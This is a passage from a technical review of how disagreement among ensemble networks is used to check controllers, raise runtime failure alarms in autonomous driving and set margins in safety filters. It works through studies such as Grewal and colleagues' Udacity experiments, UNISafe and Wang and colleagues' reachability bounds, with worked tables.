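*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the study, described the aim as "general generalizability guarantees" for a whole input region. The 2024 version states that the method cannot guarantee that the selected networks are correct.

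Agreement is more useful when one of the networks already has a guarantee. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) bounds a model's expected error by the guaranteed error of a second model plus a measure of the disagreement between them. When a specification concerns single outputs, the pairwise threshold similarly turns a guarantee for one network into a weaker guarantee for the other. Suppose a verifier has proved that controller A brakes at 6 m/s² or more whenever the obstacle is within 30 metres. If the threshold between A and B over that region is 0.5 m/s², then B always brakes at 5.5 m/s² or more there.

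There is also evidence that agreement tracks accuracy on ordinary data. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, trained the same network twice with different random seeds and counted how often the two gave different labels to test inputs. This disagreement rate was close to the error rate, though it could have been anywhere from zero, if both networks made the same mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never erred on the same input. But this result is an average over test inputs, whereas Amir and colleagues look for the largest difference over a region outside the training data, where the disagreement and error rates need not match.

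The training method also affects how much models agree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves that certain choices drive the average squared difference between independently trained models towards zero. These include combining more models and, for neural networks, searching over larger architectures. Two teams that use such a method may therefore get models with similar outputs, even on inputs where the method leads to a wrong answer.

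Disagreement can also be misleading. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes each task has a single solution. The braking task has at least two, gentle early braking and hard late braking, so two safe controllers may differ by several m/s² at the same speed and distance. Selecting for agreement would tend to discard the less common style. This does little harm if the engineer needs only one good controller, but it could remove the one with the largest margin.

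The threshold may also come from a state that the system never reaches. The region is a box that includes every combination of input values within its limits, such as a car one metre from the obstacle travelling at 20 metres per second. A controller that brakes in time never enters that state, so its command there doesn't show whether it is safe. Yet that one input could determine the controller's thresholds and get it removed. Choosing the box also takes expertise. For Aurora, somebody had to translate levels of internet congestion into limits on 30 network inputs.

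### Reward is not a specification

In the three control tasks, Amir and colleagues counted a controller as good if its average reward was above a cutoff. A controller can meet this standard and still commit violations. For Cartpole, the cutoff was 250, in trials of up to 500 steps. At a reward of 1 per step, a controller that drops the pole immediately in one trial out of ten could still average about 450 and count as good.

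The choice of networks may also have made the task easier. The 16 Aurora controllers in the first experiment came from a pool of more than 100. For the arithmetic task, Amir and colleagues trained 50 networks and used only the five that did best and the five that did worst under the new conditions. This selection left out the mediocre networks, which are probably the hardest to sort. It also relied on test results that an engineer facing truly new conditions wouldn't have.

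An engineer could check a specification directly by simulating the few surviving controllers and computing the margin of each run. Selecting those controllers first would save simulations, because the selection needs no runs under the new conditions. None of these experiments measured how many simulations this saves compared with testing all 16 controllers.

### Controllers that agree until the task changes

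No other group seems to have published a replication of these experiments. The closest later work is *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, in which Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied networks that behave identically under training conditions and differently afterwards. They trained 100 networks to imitate an optimal controller for a simulated taxi, which has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. Using a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of every outcome in a formal model, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed five jobs.

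Gross and colleagues then took five controllers that behaved identically but weighted their inputs differently, and increased the number of jobs. The table shows the probability that each controller completes every job.

| Controller | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
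| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The controllers agreed perfectly on five jobs, but this did not show which of them could manage seven. A comparison has to cover the new conditions, as it does in Amir and colleagues' method. With nine jobs, all five controllers fail, so any selection would keep a poor one.

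The majority vote matched the best controller up to seven jobs, but with eight it failed completely while controller 2 still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Gross and colleagues also let the model checker choose, in every state, among the actions that at least one of the five would take. Some sequence of these choices completed even ten jobs with certainty. The right actions were therefore among those the five controllers proposed, but no single controller or majority chose them consistently. Finding them required a formal model of the taxi task, but the checker had to examine only 6,209 states instead of 72,064.

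## Warning of failures while the system runs

Comparing controllers in advance covers only the conditions that engineers thought to include. On the road, a car may encounter conditions they left out, with no time to run simulations or a verifier. An ensemble of small networks can still be used there because it processes a camera image in milliseconds. If its members start to disagree, an alarm can alert the driver or trigger a safe stop before the car violates its specification.

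### From disagreement to an alarm

Suppose five networks each turn a camera image into a steering angle that should keep the car in its lane. The alarm works as follows:

1. For every image, compute the standard deviation of the five angles.
2. Divide the drive into short windows, for example of one second, and reduce each window to one score. The mean smooths out brief spikes in disagreement, while the maximum keeps them.
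3. Before the car goes into use, compute the window scores on drives under normal conditions, and set a threshold that few of them exceed.
4. During operation, raise the alarm when a window's score exceeds the threshold.

Engineers can set this threshold without examples of failures. But normal drives show only how often the alarm will sound when nothing is wrong, not how many failures it will catch.

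The table shows the effect of different thresholds over an hour of driving, or 3,600 one-second windows. In this invented example, scores are exponentially distributed, with a mean of 0.5 degrees in normal windows and 5 degrees just before a failure. A threshold of *t* degrees then causes false alarms in a fraction e^(−*t*/0.5) of normal windows and catches a fraction e^(−*t*/5) of failures.

| Normal windows below the threshold | Threshold | False alarms per hour | Failures caught |
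|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5° | 180 | 74% |
| 99% | 2.3° | 36 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 3.5° | 3.6 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 4.6° | 0.36 | 40% |

Moving from the first row to the last cuts false alarms by a factor of 500 but raises the share of missed failures from 26 to 60 percent. The right choice depends on what the alarm does, since a driver may put up with a warning light that comes on a few times an hour but not with a car that stops that often.

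The alarm also has to come early enough. At 30 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 1.7 seconds to stop, so an alarm one second before the car leaves the road comes too late for it to stop. Longer windows give steadier scores, but they delay the alarm if the system has to wait for the window to end.

### The Udacity study

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested such alarms on DAVE-2, a network NVIDIA designed to steer a car from camera images. The car drove at 30 miles per hour around closed tracks in the Udacity simulator, and leaving the track counted as a failure. The networks were trained on more than 32,000 images from drives in sunny weather.

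The test data came from more than 70 existing simulations with 265 failures. In 21 of these simulations the car drove in extreme conditions such as snow at night, and in 30 it drove in milder rain, fog or snow. In others it drove in sunshine, but the steering network had a planted fault, such as inadequate training.

Grewal and colleagues tested ensembles of 2 to 120 networks and Monte Carlo dropout with 2 to 128 passes per image. They used the maximum score in each window because the mean had performed worse in earlier research. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, to the scores from normal drives and tried thresholds that 95 to 99.999 percent of normal windows should stay below.

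The results were compared with those of two existing alarms, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. ThirdEye computes its score from attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influenced the steering.

The table gives averages, in percent, over windows one, two and three seconds before each failure. Each method uses the threshold that worked best for it.

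| Method | Precision | Recall | F3 | F3, extreme weather | F3, milder weather | F3, planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78 | 94 | 90 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79 | 96 | 92 | 87 | 93 | 95 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37 | 92 | 76 | 71 | 67 | 90 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 75 | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 66 | 47 | 84 |

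The F3 score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F3 = 10*PR*/(9*P* + *R*) = 10*C*/(10*C* + 9*M* + *A*),

where *C* is the number of failures caught, *M* the number missed and *A* the number of false alarms. Each missed failure therefore lowers the score as much as nine false alarms. Grewal and colleagues chose this weighting because a missed failure can cause an accident, while a false alarm usually costs much less. An alarm with 100 percent recall and 50 percent precision has an F3 of 91 percent, but one with 50 percent recall and 100 percent precision has only 53 percent.

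This weighting makes the score easy to inflate. If half the windows in a test set come just before a failure, an alarm that sounds constantly also gets 91 percent. F3 scores are therefore comparable only between methods tested on the same data. On real roads, where failures are rare, the same alarm would have much lower precision.

The ensembles had the best average scores, and an ensemble of five networks caught as many failures as one of fifty. The larger ensemble's main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms in extreme weather, where its precision was 100 percent, compared with 42 percent for ensembles of five and ten. SelfOracle did better than both smaller ensembles in that weather, although the paper concludes that deep ensembles outperform SelfOracle under all conditions. Dropout was not significantly better than SelfOracle overall.

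The source of the false alarms is unclear. Grewal and colleagues say they counted them on sunny drives, but they also write that precision reflects the abnormal conditions. At 42 percent precision, a monitor that catches 50 failures also raises about 70 false alarms. If one sunny window in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, 70 false alarms would take about 19 hours of sunny driving, far more than a few laps. Most of them probably occurred when the weather was bad and unfamiliar to the ensemble members but the car stayed on the track.

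### Warning time and cost

The alarms were less reliable further ahead of a failure. The ensemble of 50 caught every failure one second ahead, 99 percent at two seconds and 84 percent at three. In milder weather it caught only 70 percent at three seconds. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in this simulator that found that three seconds is enough time to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour, so the 84 percent better indicates how many failures the alarm could prevent than the average F3 of 94 percent does.

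An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor without a graphics card, and an ensemble of 50 took 17.7. Dropout with 32 passes took 13.6 milliseconds and SelfOracle 12.8, while ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as a deep ensemble. The 50 networks needed 1.37 gigabytes of memory, compared with 7.3 for ThirdEye and 27.6 for SelfOracle. The ensembles need little time and memory partly because each DAVE-2 network takes up less than 5 megabytes.

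### How far the Udacity result reaches

The study covers one simulator, one network design and one task, lane keeping. The failures came from weather the networks had never seen or from faults researchers had planted. The study did not test the alarm on failures in familiar conditions, where all ensemble members may make the same mistake.

The planted faults also tested the ensemble only indirectly. Faulty networks drove the recorded laps, but the ensemble members were sound networks that could drive several laps without leaving the track. The ensemble therefore could not detect the fault directly, and was apparently reacting to unusual views of the road as the car drifted off course. An ensemble whose members all had the same fault might not have disagreed.

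Grewal and colleagues chose the best settings and thresholds using the same failures they report results on, so an engineer who had to choose in advance would probably do somewhat worse. They also set the thresholds using little normal driving, only one sunny simulation for each of the three groups of tests. A lap takes roughly six minutes and produces about 5,500 images at 15 per second. These images make only a few hundred windows, too few to observe a score that one window in 1,000 should exceed, so the threshold depends on how well the gamma curve fits the rarest scores.

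### Predicting the violation directly

In the lane-keeping alarm, the networks disagree about a steering angle, and engineers hope that this disagreement precedes a violation. Neural predictive monitoring trains a network to predict the violation itself. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, extended this method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state. In outline, it works as follows:

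1. For many sample states, work out whether the system can reach an unsafe state from there. This analysis is usually too slow to run during operation.
2. Train a network to predict the answer.
3. During operation, predict the answer for the current state and use conformal prediction to measure how uncertain it is.
4. Reject the prediction if the uncertainty is too high.
5. Retrain the network on the kinds of states where it was uncertain.

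Conformal prediction can measure this uncertainty by giving each answer a p-value, which is low if the answer fits the current state worse than it fits most calibration states with that answer. Suppose "safe" has a p-value of 0.60 and "unsafe" 0.01. At 95 percent confidence, the monitor keeps only answers with p-values above 0.05, so it predicts "safe". If the p-values were 0.30 and 0.20, it would keep both answers and reject the prediction. It could also reject the prediction if both p-values were below 0.05, because the state would then resemble neither the safe nor the unsafe calibration states.

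When the monitor rejects a prediction, it is unclear whether a violation is coming. The system needs a rule for such cases, and the cautious rule is to act as if the state were unsafe. This makes the rejection rate (the share of all predictions that the monitor rejects) as important as the detection rate (the share of wrong predictions that it rejects). Suppose 50 of 10,000 predictions are wrong and the monitor rejects 400, including 45 of the wrong ones. The detection rate is 90 percent and the rejection rate is 4 percent. The monitor misses five wrong predictions, and the system acts cautiously 355 times unnecessarily. Rejecting 400 predictions at random would catch only about two of the wrong ones.

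Cairoli and colleagues report highly accurate predictions and error detection, and narrow prediction regions that achieve the guaranteed coverage. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) adds that rejection and retraining do not depend on the type of system. It contrasts them with a drone monitor that uses a verifier to find regions where the network might wrongly predict safety. Neural predictive monitoring gets its uncertainty from conformal prediction, not an ensemble, so its results are not evidence for using disagreement as an alarm. An ensemble could also predict safety, and its members would then disagree about whether the system is safe rather than how to steer.

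### Newer driving models

No study seems to have repeated the Udacity experiment on another simulator or a physical car. The closest test of deep ensembles on newer models gave a much weaker result. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied planners that turn camera images into a path for the next three seconds, using real drives from the nuScenes data set. It counted a plan as a collision if it came within one metre of another road user, as about 8 percent of plans did.

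For each of two planners, UniAD and VAD, disagreement was measured as the distance between the endpoints of the paths planned by an ensemble of five models. This measure predicted collisions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.60 for UniAD and 0.63 for VAD, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monte Carlo dropout reached 0.64 for UniAD on the recorded drives but fell to 0.50 in a simulator where the planner's actions affected what happened next. The simulator figure is uncertain because it comes from only 14 scenes.

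The choice of score made a large difference. When each member of the same UniAD ensemble instead voted on whether its plan would lead to a collision, by overlapping another road user's predicted path, the area rose from 0.60 to 0.82. The ensemble contributed little to this improvement, because the same overlap check on a single planner reached 0.79. For VAD, the single planner did slightly better than the vote, at 0.72 against 0.70.

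This is compatible with the Udacity result because the failures were different. A lane-keeping network in a snowstorm receives images unlike its training data, while most collisions in ordinary traffic involve familiar-looking scenes. The ensembles were also less varied than a full deep ensemble, since Xiong and colleagues retrained only the parts from the planners' second training stage. All five members shared the remaining parts, so any object those parts failed to detect could be missing for every member. The available computing resources were enough to train ensembles for only two of the four planners in the study.

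*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a planner that generates many candidate paths and applies a safety rule when their speeds vary too much. On one benchmark, the rule reduced collisions with vehicles from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre. The variance was high at intersections and bends, where several speeds may be reasonable. *Centaur* (2025) found that its best uncertainty measure identified 62.8 percent of a planner's failures. Switching to a cautious backup path after each alarm lowered the overall driving score, and measures that identified more failures lowered it further.

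In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), failures were much more common when Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty was high. Across 113,000 simulated driving episodes, cars crashed, left the road or failed to finish in 1.0 percent of the least uncertain tenth and 15.0 percent of the most uncertain tenth. After a simple correction, the uncertainty also gave well-calibrated failure probabilities on new maps. But if an alarm went off for every episode in the most uncertain tenth, 85 percent of the alarms would be false. The figures cover whole episodes, so they also don't show how early a warning would come.

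### Alarms trained on failures

Several recent alarms are trained on recorded failures instead of measuring disagreement. Xiong and colleagues' monitor uses a planner's internal signals and its predictions of other vehicles' paths, and it reached an area of at least 0.90 for all four planners. In simulated emergencies, braking whenever the alarm sounded reduced the share of runs in which UniAD collided from 63.9 to 23.7 percent. Because these runs were all emergencies, they could not measure how often the monitor would cause needless braking in normal traffic.

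*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar monitor on three planners in the CARLA simulator. *BATON* (2026) tried to predict when drivers on real roads would take back control from an automated system. Drivers may also do this when nothing is wrong. The table shows what the best alarms detected at a fixed false-alarm rate.

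| Source | Target | False alarms allowed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Planned collisions, four planners | One every 30 seconds | 71–84% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Planned collisions, four planners | One every 2 minutes | 34–54% |
| Liang and colleagues | Collisions and rule violations, one planner | 5% of frames | 50% |
| *BATON* | Drivers taking control | One per hour | 28% |

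At 20 frames per second, a 5 percent limit on false positives still allows one falsely flagged frame per second on average. One false alarm per hour is closer to what a driver might accept, but at that rate the best model missed most events. More information about the system can give longer warning times. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) combined signals from all the main modules of the Apollo driving system and achieved median warning times of 2.8 and 4.2 seconds in two simulated settings, also with 5 percent false positives.

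Simple signals can predict failures well. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) used the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path to predict large planning errors by VAD. The area under the curve was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for a monitor that read the planner's internal signals. The Udacity study made no such comparison, and a rule based on the car's position in its lane might have predicted some of the same failures.

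Tests on physical cars have so far used small models and alarms not based on ensemble disagreement. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) included camera-driven racing cars called Donkey Cars, and found that when predicting far ahead, it was easier to predict a calibrated probability of staying safe than a yes-or-no answer. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) used the same kind of car on a 20-metre indoor track. Two of its four types of anomaly changed the camera images, but the other two showed up only in the steering signals. An ensemble given only the images would be unlikely to disagree in those two cases.

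## Using disagreement to set safety margins in control

An alarm only helps if a driver or another component reacts in time. A safety filter instead replaces the controller's next action with a safer one when it predicts that the action would lead to a violation. This requires an estimate of how close to danger the system can get and still escape, which depends on how the system responds to its controls. Engineers who learn that response from data can use an ensemble's disagreement to decide how large a safety margin to add.

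### States from which failure is unavoidable

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 26 metres from the obstacle. It hasn't violated the specification yet, but full braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres, so it will stop at most 1 metre from the obstacle instead of the required 2. Reachability analysis finds all states like this one, where no sequence of actions can prevent a violation. The remaining states form the safe set.

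A value function separates the two. It gives each state the lowest margin that the system will reach from there if it acts as well as possible. For the braking car at distance *d* and speed *v*, the value is *d* − *v*²/16 − 2, which is −1 at 26 metres and 3 at 30 metres. Most systems have no such simple formula, so engineers compute the value from a rule that links each state to the next:

value of a state = the smaller of its current margin and the best value that any action can reach in the next step.

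Taking the smaller number means that a run still counts as a failure if the system breaks a rule and then recovers.

The filter predicts the next state under the nominal controller, which does the actual task, and checks that state's value. If the value is above a small threshold, the nominal controller keeps control. Otherwise, a takeover controller picks the action that leads to the highest value. Suppose the nominal controller lets the car coast at 20 metres per second, covering 2 metres in each tenth of a second. At 30 metres from the obstacle, coasting leads to a state with value 1, so the filter allows it. At 28 metres, coasting would lead to a value of −1, so the takeover controller brakes fully and stops the car 3 metres from the obstacle.

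The classical method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes a value function on a grid of states, which is practical only for systems with a few variables. For larger systems, engineers train a network to approximate the value function, usually by reinforcement learning, but the network's values are not guaranteed to be correct.

### Members that model the system's response

Both methods also need a model of how the system moves. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, learn this model with an ensemble of five networks and use the spread of their predictions as a bound on the model's error. They assume that the system has no random noise and that its rate of change has the form

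rate of change = *f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x*)*u*,

where *x* is the state and *u* is the control. For the car, *f*₁ could describe drag and the slope of the road, and *f*₂ how strongly the brakes respond to the command. Each network predicts both parts. The average predictions serve as the model, and the error in each part can be anything within three standard deviations of the members' predictions, *σ*₁ and *σ*₂. The largest total error is therefore

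3*σ*₁(*x*) + 3*σ*₂(*x*)|*u*|.

If the state has several variables, each has its own bound of this kind. The value function then describes a game in which the controller picks the best action and an imaginary opponent picks the worst errors within these bounds. The worst error always lies at one end of its range, which makes each step of the game easy to solve.

The safe set shrinks where the ensemble members disagree. Suppose they predict a full-braking deceleration of 8 m/s² on average on the dry road, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The worst case is 7.7 m/s², so at 20 metres per second the stopping distance grows from 25 to 26 metres. On the wet slope, they predict 5 m/s² on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The worst case is 3.2 m/s², so the stopping distance grows from 40 to 62.5 metres and the filter has to intervene much earlier.

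Wang and colleagues prove that the system stays safe when it starts from any state in this reduced set, provided the true model error lies inside the bound at every state. Disagreement alone can't establish that this condition holds. With five members, no prediction can be more than two standard deviations from their average, so the range always includes all five predictions. But if all five overestimate the braking, the true deceleration may still lie outside the range. A car that decelerated at only 3 m/s² on the wet slope would need almost 67 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle. Wang and colleagues call their measure heuristic and acknowledge that the bounds may not match the real errors.

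They first tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. Because they knew its true equations, they could compute the true safe set and compare it with four estimates, all based on networks trained on 300 samples:

- The ensemble bound gave a safe set that lay entirely inside the true one.
- The average prediction without any bound gave a set that included unsafe states.
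- A conformal bound with 95 percent coverage, calibrated on 5,000 more samples, gave an empty set. It used the same width at every state, and that width was too large for any state to count as safe.
- A simplified ensemble bound, which always assumed the largest possible *u*, gave a smaller set than the full bound. It allowed for errors in the controls' effect even when the controls were barely in use.

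The comparison with conformal prediction is somewhat unfair. Dividing its scores by the ensemble's spread would have made the conformal bound vary with the state too, but the experiment did not test this version.

The second test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which carried a load at constant speed and had to stay inside a rectangle. The ensemble trained on 120 drives of about five seconds each. The robot left the rectangle from two starting states that were safe according to the average prediction alone, but stayed inside from two nearby states in the ensemble's safe set. In another run, a filter based on the ensemble kept the robot inside, while one based on a standard textbook model intervened too late. These runs show that the method can work on a real robot, but they are too few to estimate how often it fails. The method relies on a grid, and Wang and colleagues say it scales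 poorly to systems with more variables.

Such a bound can also be too cautious. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) points out that it allows the disturbance to stay at its maximum throughout a run, although many real disturbances are strong but brief, and proposes limiting the total disturbance over the run. This objection is weaker for model errors, because a model that overestimates braking power probably does so throughout the stop.

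### Members that model a world seen through cameras

A robot that works from camera images has no short list of state variables to put on a grid. A world model is a network that compresses the images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action changes it. A latent safety filter learns its value function from runs that the world model generates. A second network, trained on images labelled as showing a failure or not, supplies the margin.

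Imagined runs can be wrong where the world model has no data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area during training. When the car drives into that area in an imagined run, it suddenly reappears in a safe place, so a value function trained on such runs learns that entering the area is harmless.

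Their method, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks that predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. It treats high disagreement as a failure:

margin = the smaller of the learned failure margin and *κ*(*ε* − *u*),

where *u* is now the disagreement, *ε* is a threshold and *κ* is a positive constant. The margin is negative whenever disagreement exceeds the threshold, even if the image looks harmless. Because the value function looks ahead, the takeover controller learns to steer away before the system reaches such a state.

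The measure of disagreement has the same form as mutual information, but uses a different kind of entropy that has an exact formula for normal distributions. For two members that predict one number with the same standard deviation *σ* and means *Δ* apart, it comes to

−ln[(1 + e^(−*Δ*²/(4*σ*²)))/2].

If two ensemble members' predictions differ by 1 metre, the disagreement score is 0.38 when both predict noise of 0.5 metres, but only 0.03 when both predict noise of 2 metres. The same gap therefore produces a lower score where the outcome is expected to be noisier.

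Seo and colleagues set the threshold using held-out runs from the same source as the training data. For each run, they find the level that 95 percent of its disagreement values stay below, then apply conformal prediction to these levels. With 100 runs, the threshold is the 96th smallest level. For a new run from the same source, there is at least a 95 percent chance that disagreement exceeds the threshold in no more than 5 percent of steps. Like an alarm threshold set on normal drives, this threshold limits false alarms but does not guarantee a detection rate.

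The disagreement threshold has a large effect on the result. In one test, all 1,000 training runs of a simulated car avoided the failure region, so only disagreement could reveal it. The table shows how well the value function classified states when the threshold changed by 0.3. Disagreement in a ten-member ensemble can't exceed 2.3.

| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
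|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% |

In another test, Seo and colleagues varied how much the training data covered failures by adding different numbers of random runs, some of which hit an obstacle, to 1,000 expert runs that never did. The table gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that the value function classified correctly.

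| Random runs added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without disagreement | 50% | 79% | 84% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| With disagreement | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

Disagreement helped most when the data contained few failures, and made no difference once 500 random runs covered failures well. On its own, it would have caused excessive caution beyond the edge of the map, an area that was unfamiliar but safe, so Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the disagreement penalty there. Engineers working with a real robot may not know which unfamiliar states are harmless.

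### Results with a robot arm

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tested two nominal controllers, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that imitated 200 safe runs. They repeated the test with blocks of different size, weight and friction. Each entry shows the percentage of runs that failed, followed by the percentage that ran out of time.

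| Blocks and controller | No filter | Filter without disagreement | Filter with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, reinforcement learning | 41 / 1 | 30 / 1 | 20 / 8 |
| Standard, imitation | 44 / 4 | 51 / 7 | 15 / 28 |
| Varied, reinforcement learning | 52 / 0 | 49 / 0 | 22 / 14 |
| Varied, imitation | 58 / 25 | 62 / 20 | 31 / 31 |

The imitation controller performed worse with the filter without disagreement, presumably because the filter replaced some actions with ones whose safety it overestimated. The filter with disagreement cut failures by roughly half or more in every row. It also raised the share of successful runs in every row, so it wasn't avoiding failures just by holding the arm still. But in the first row it replaced 38 percent of the actions, compared with 7 percent for the filter without disagreement.

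Using the plain variance of the members' predictions instead lowered the failure rate in the first row further, to 18 percent, but left 28 percent of the runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues explain that variance also includes aleatoric uncertainty, so a filter based on it intervenes too often.

A milder alternative is to subtract disagreement from the reward while training the nominal controller. A controller trained this way still failed in 63 percent of runs with standard blocks, and adding the filter reduced the failure rate to 26 percent. Progress on the task can outweigh a penalty on the reward but not a failure in the value function.

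In a test on a real robot arm playing the tower game Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 8 percent of the replays when the safety filter used disagreement and in 82 percent when it didn't. However, the replayed actions don't adjust after the filter moves the arm, so they may then miss the tower altogether, which would prevent some collapses by accident. Because every original run ended in a collapse, the test also doesn't measure how often the filter would interrupt safe play.

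The takeover controller can itself lead the robot into unfamiliar situations, so Seo and colleagues add a rule that halts the robot and asks for human help if disagreement is above the threshold even for the takeover action. In their demonstration, changing the colour of the target block did not trigger the halt, but drastically changing the scene did. Halting is more suitable for a robot arm beside a tower of blocks than for a car on a motorway, where stopping can be dangerous.

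### Dangers that produce little disagreement

The threshold guards only against situations in which the members' predictions differ. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe and an unsafe state can share the same latent state, in which case the filter treats them alike. UNISafe's members all take the same latent state as input, so their disagreement can't reflect a detail that it leaves out.

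The system may also respond differently than it did in training, even when everything looks familiar. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble members' disagreement stayed low there, and the car collided despite UNISafe's filter. Seo and colleagues state that UNISafe assumes no unknown disturbances, so this test went beyond what they claim for it. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the camera image that follows and becomes more cautious as the errors grow.

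Randomness can also be dangerous even when the members have learned it correctly. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses. Turning right avoids an obstacle on average but can end in a collision, while driving straight is safe either way. Their filter lets an opponent choose the worst plausible next state, much as Wang and colleagues do, but excludes unfamiliar states because the opponent could exploit the world model's mistakes there to make safe actions look dangerous. On a real robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44 to 13 percent.

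### Members that judge safety

In the methods so far, the ensemble members predict how the system will move, and a single value function classifies that motion as safe or unsafe. Tabbara and colleagues instead train an ensemble of five value functions that differ only in their random starting parameters. Each has its own takeover controller. Their simulated car has to overtake a slower vehicle while another comes towards it. The nominal controller drives ahead regardless of both vehicles.

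Each member's value function estimates how well its own takeover controller would do from a given state. To correct for overestimates, Tabbara and colleagues ran each takeover controller from 10,000 calibration states and used conformal prediction to find an amount to subtract from its values. The result is a lower bound that should be too high at most 6 percent of the time. At each step, the ensemble works as follows:

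1. Predict the next state under the nominal controller.
2. Compute all five lower bounds for that state.
3. If the highest bound is above zero, let the nominal controller continue.
4. Otherwise, hand over to the takeover controller with the highest bound.

The nominal controller thus keeps control if even one member's bound permits it. If the five bounds are −1.2, −0.8, 0.3, −0.5 and −2.0, the nominal controller keeps driving the car because of the 0.3, although the other four bounds indicate a takeover.

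A good argument for using the highest of the five bounds is that a state is safe if any controller can keep the car safe from there, so one correct approval is enough. But the highest bound is also the one most likely to be an overestimate. If the members' errors were independent and each bound were too high 6 percent of the time, at least one of the five would be too high 27 percent of the time.

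The table shows the results of 50 trials for each version, with the members in order of the correction that conformal prediction gave them.

| Filter | Correction | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 (46%) |
| Member 3 | 0.87 | 1 (2%) |
| Member 4 | 1.04 | 2 (4%) |
| Member 5 | 1.16 | 3 (6%) |
| Member 1 | 1.61 | 4 (8%) |
| Member 2 | 2.37 | 11 (22%) |
| Ensemble | – | 2 (4%) |
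| Ensemble that keeps one takeover controller until the danger is over | – | 3 (6%) |

Every filter was much better than no filter. Tabbara and colleagues write that the ensemble matched its best member, but their table gives violation rates of 4 percent for the ensemble and 2 percent for member 3. With 50 trials each, that is two violations against one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Two violations in 50 trials show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate is below about 12 percent.

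The ensemble's main benefit is protection against a bad member. An engineer who trained a single value function might have ended up with member 2. Member 2's large correction probably helps, because it lowers that member's bounds and makes them less likely to be the highest. But the corrections also rank the members in the same order as the violation rates do, so an engineer could have used them to pick member 3 before running the trials, without needing an ensemble.

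Member 2 also shows that more caution can be less safe. Its large correction made it take over too early, when the other vehicles were still far away. Its takeover controller had trained mostly on states close to danger, and Tabbara and colleagues think it behaved unpredictably in other states. They did not test the opposite rule, under which the nominal controller continues only if none of the five members triggers a takeover. Member 2 could then have triggered one at any time, though a better takeover controller could still have been in charge.

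### Permissive and cautious rules

The choice of rule matters most when the members make different mistakes. Suppose five members each wrongly approve 10 percent of unsafe actions and wrongly reject 10 percent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| The nominal controller continues if | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At least one member approves | 41% | 0.001% |
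| At least three approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five approve | 0.001% | 41% |

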